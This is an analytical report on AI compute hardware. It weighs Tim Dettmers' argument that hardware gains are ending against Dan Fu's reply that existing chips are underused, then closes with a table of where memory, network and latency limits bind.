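In NVIDIA's own measurements, Vera Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on agent workloads (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Since Rubin has 2.4 times the GB300's memory bandwidth and 3.5 times its 8-bit compute, the 30-fold gain was probably measured at a speed that the GB300 can barely reach. The average gain across all uses is likely to be much smaller.

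### Dettmers and Fu on the end of hardware gains

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods of running models with fewer bits per number, argues that hardware is close to its physical limits. Shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic faster than that of moving data, and larger memories are slower because the data has farther to travel. Dettmers says that GPUs stopped improving much for their cost around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time changes such as HBM, matrix units, and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects rack-level improvements to run out by 2026 or 2027. Since steady progress in AI takes exponentially more resources, scaling would then have only a year or two left.

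Dan Fu, one of the inventors of FlashAttention, replied that developers are far from fully using the hardware they already have. Recent training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's reached only about 20% of the chips' 8-bit peak, and inference often uses less. Fu also pointed out that developers trained the models now released on clusters built a year or more earlier. Better software, newer chips and larger clusters could therefore provide much more useful compute without new physics.

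The record of NVIDIA's chips partly supports Dettmers. Peak arithmetic speed rose 280-fold from the V100 to Rubin, and a factor of almost nine came from using shorter numbers. Developers cannot shorten numbers many more times, because 4-bit numbers leave little to cut. Rubin does four times the 16-bit arithmetic of an H100 but uses two large dies where the H100 has one. The 16-bit speed per die therefore doubled in four years, which is about 1.2-fold a year, compared with the 1.35-fold trend in Dean's forecast. The 8-bit speed per die grew about 1.45-fold a year, because NVIDIA chose to devote more silicon to 8-bit arithmetic.

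However, the claim that cost-performance stalled in 2018 is too strong. A Rubin GPU costs about as much per hour to own and power as an H100 cost to rent in 2024, and it is four times as fast in the same 16-bit format. The H100's rental price includes the cloud provider's profit, which explains some of that gain but probably not most of it.

Moving from eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks brought a large gain. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an analysis by the investor Wing VC, cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which a B200 generated 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. Vera Rubin still has 72 GPUs in a rack, so NVIDIA has not repeated that step, which is consistent with Dettmers' argument that such gains come once.

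Several results from 2026 support Fu on inference. According to Wing VC, AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the same model between February and May, after three changes to open-source software. This 19-fold gain is stronger evidence that AMD's early software was poor than it is of anything about chips in general. NVIDIA's software was already good, but The Decoder reports that it became 2.7 times as fast on unchanged hardware in MLPerf, MLCommons' set of speed tests. In the same round of tests, AMD gained 3.1-fold from a new generation of chips.

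Better use of memory can also get more output from the same GPUs. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s. Keeping old KV caches on shared solid-state drives produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as using HBM alone. With HBM alone, 60% of the prefill work was spent recomputing text the system had already processed. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so other workloads may gain less.

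The evidence from training supports Fu's view less strongly. Beam's MFU on GB300s was about half of what Meta got from H100s with Llama 3. Reflection's fixes during the run showed that some of its losses were avoidable, but utilisation could also be low because arithmetic speed has grown faster than network and memory speed, as Dettmers says. Developers cannot recover all of the unused capacity with better code. Decode at small batch sizes, for example, cannot use most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity however good the software is.

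Raising training utilisation from 20% to 40% is worth about five months of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate, so even a full recovery would not sustain growth for long. Fu is right that there is room for large gains over the next few years, but many of them will run out, as Dettmers argues.

Neither point settles how far AI can go. Dettmers' prediction covers 2026 and 2027, so it could still come true, but the supply of 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year and OpenAI plans to use 400,000 more GPUs. The weakest premise is that slower hardware improvement will stall capabilities. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up after 2024 without a comparable jump in chip performance, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

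### Where each limit binds

The table gives rough figures for current hardware. Several depend heavily on batch size, model design or the number format.

| Limit | What it affects | Where it binds | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM supply | Number of chips built | Now, possibly until 2030 | New factories, less HBM per chip |
| Memory bandwidth in pre-training | MFU | Matrices under about 1,370 wide at 8 bits on Rubin, or too few tokens per expert | Larger batches, wider experts, fused kernels |
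| Memory bandwidth in decode | Speed and cost of generated text | Under about 460 requests at once for a dense model on Rubin; at any batch size when reading long caches | Larger batches, smaller caches, speculative decoding |
| Memory capacity | Model size and agents per GPU | When weights, activations or caches fill the HBM | Sharding, recomputation, moving idle caches elsewhere |
| CPU-to-GPU transfers and CPU memory speed | MFU when offloading | Under about 11,000 tokens per GPU per step on Rubin | Faster CPU memory and links, larger batches |
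| Network bandwidth in a cluster | MFU of the largest runs | About 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP on current racks | Larger scale-up domains, faster links, larger batches |
| Network bandwidth between sites | Cost of synchronising | Probably runs that need more than 10 GW | More fibre, less frequent exchanges |
| Latency | Shortest possible training time | In three months, about 3 × 10^30 FLOP with good utilisation and 2 × 10^31 at most | Larger critical batch size, shallower models, shorter delays |
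| Long attempts in reinforcement learning | Number of weight updates | About 3,900 in three months if each waits for 100,000 tokens | Asynchronous training, faster decode |
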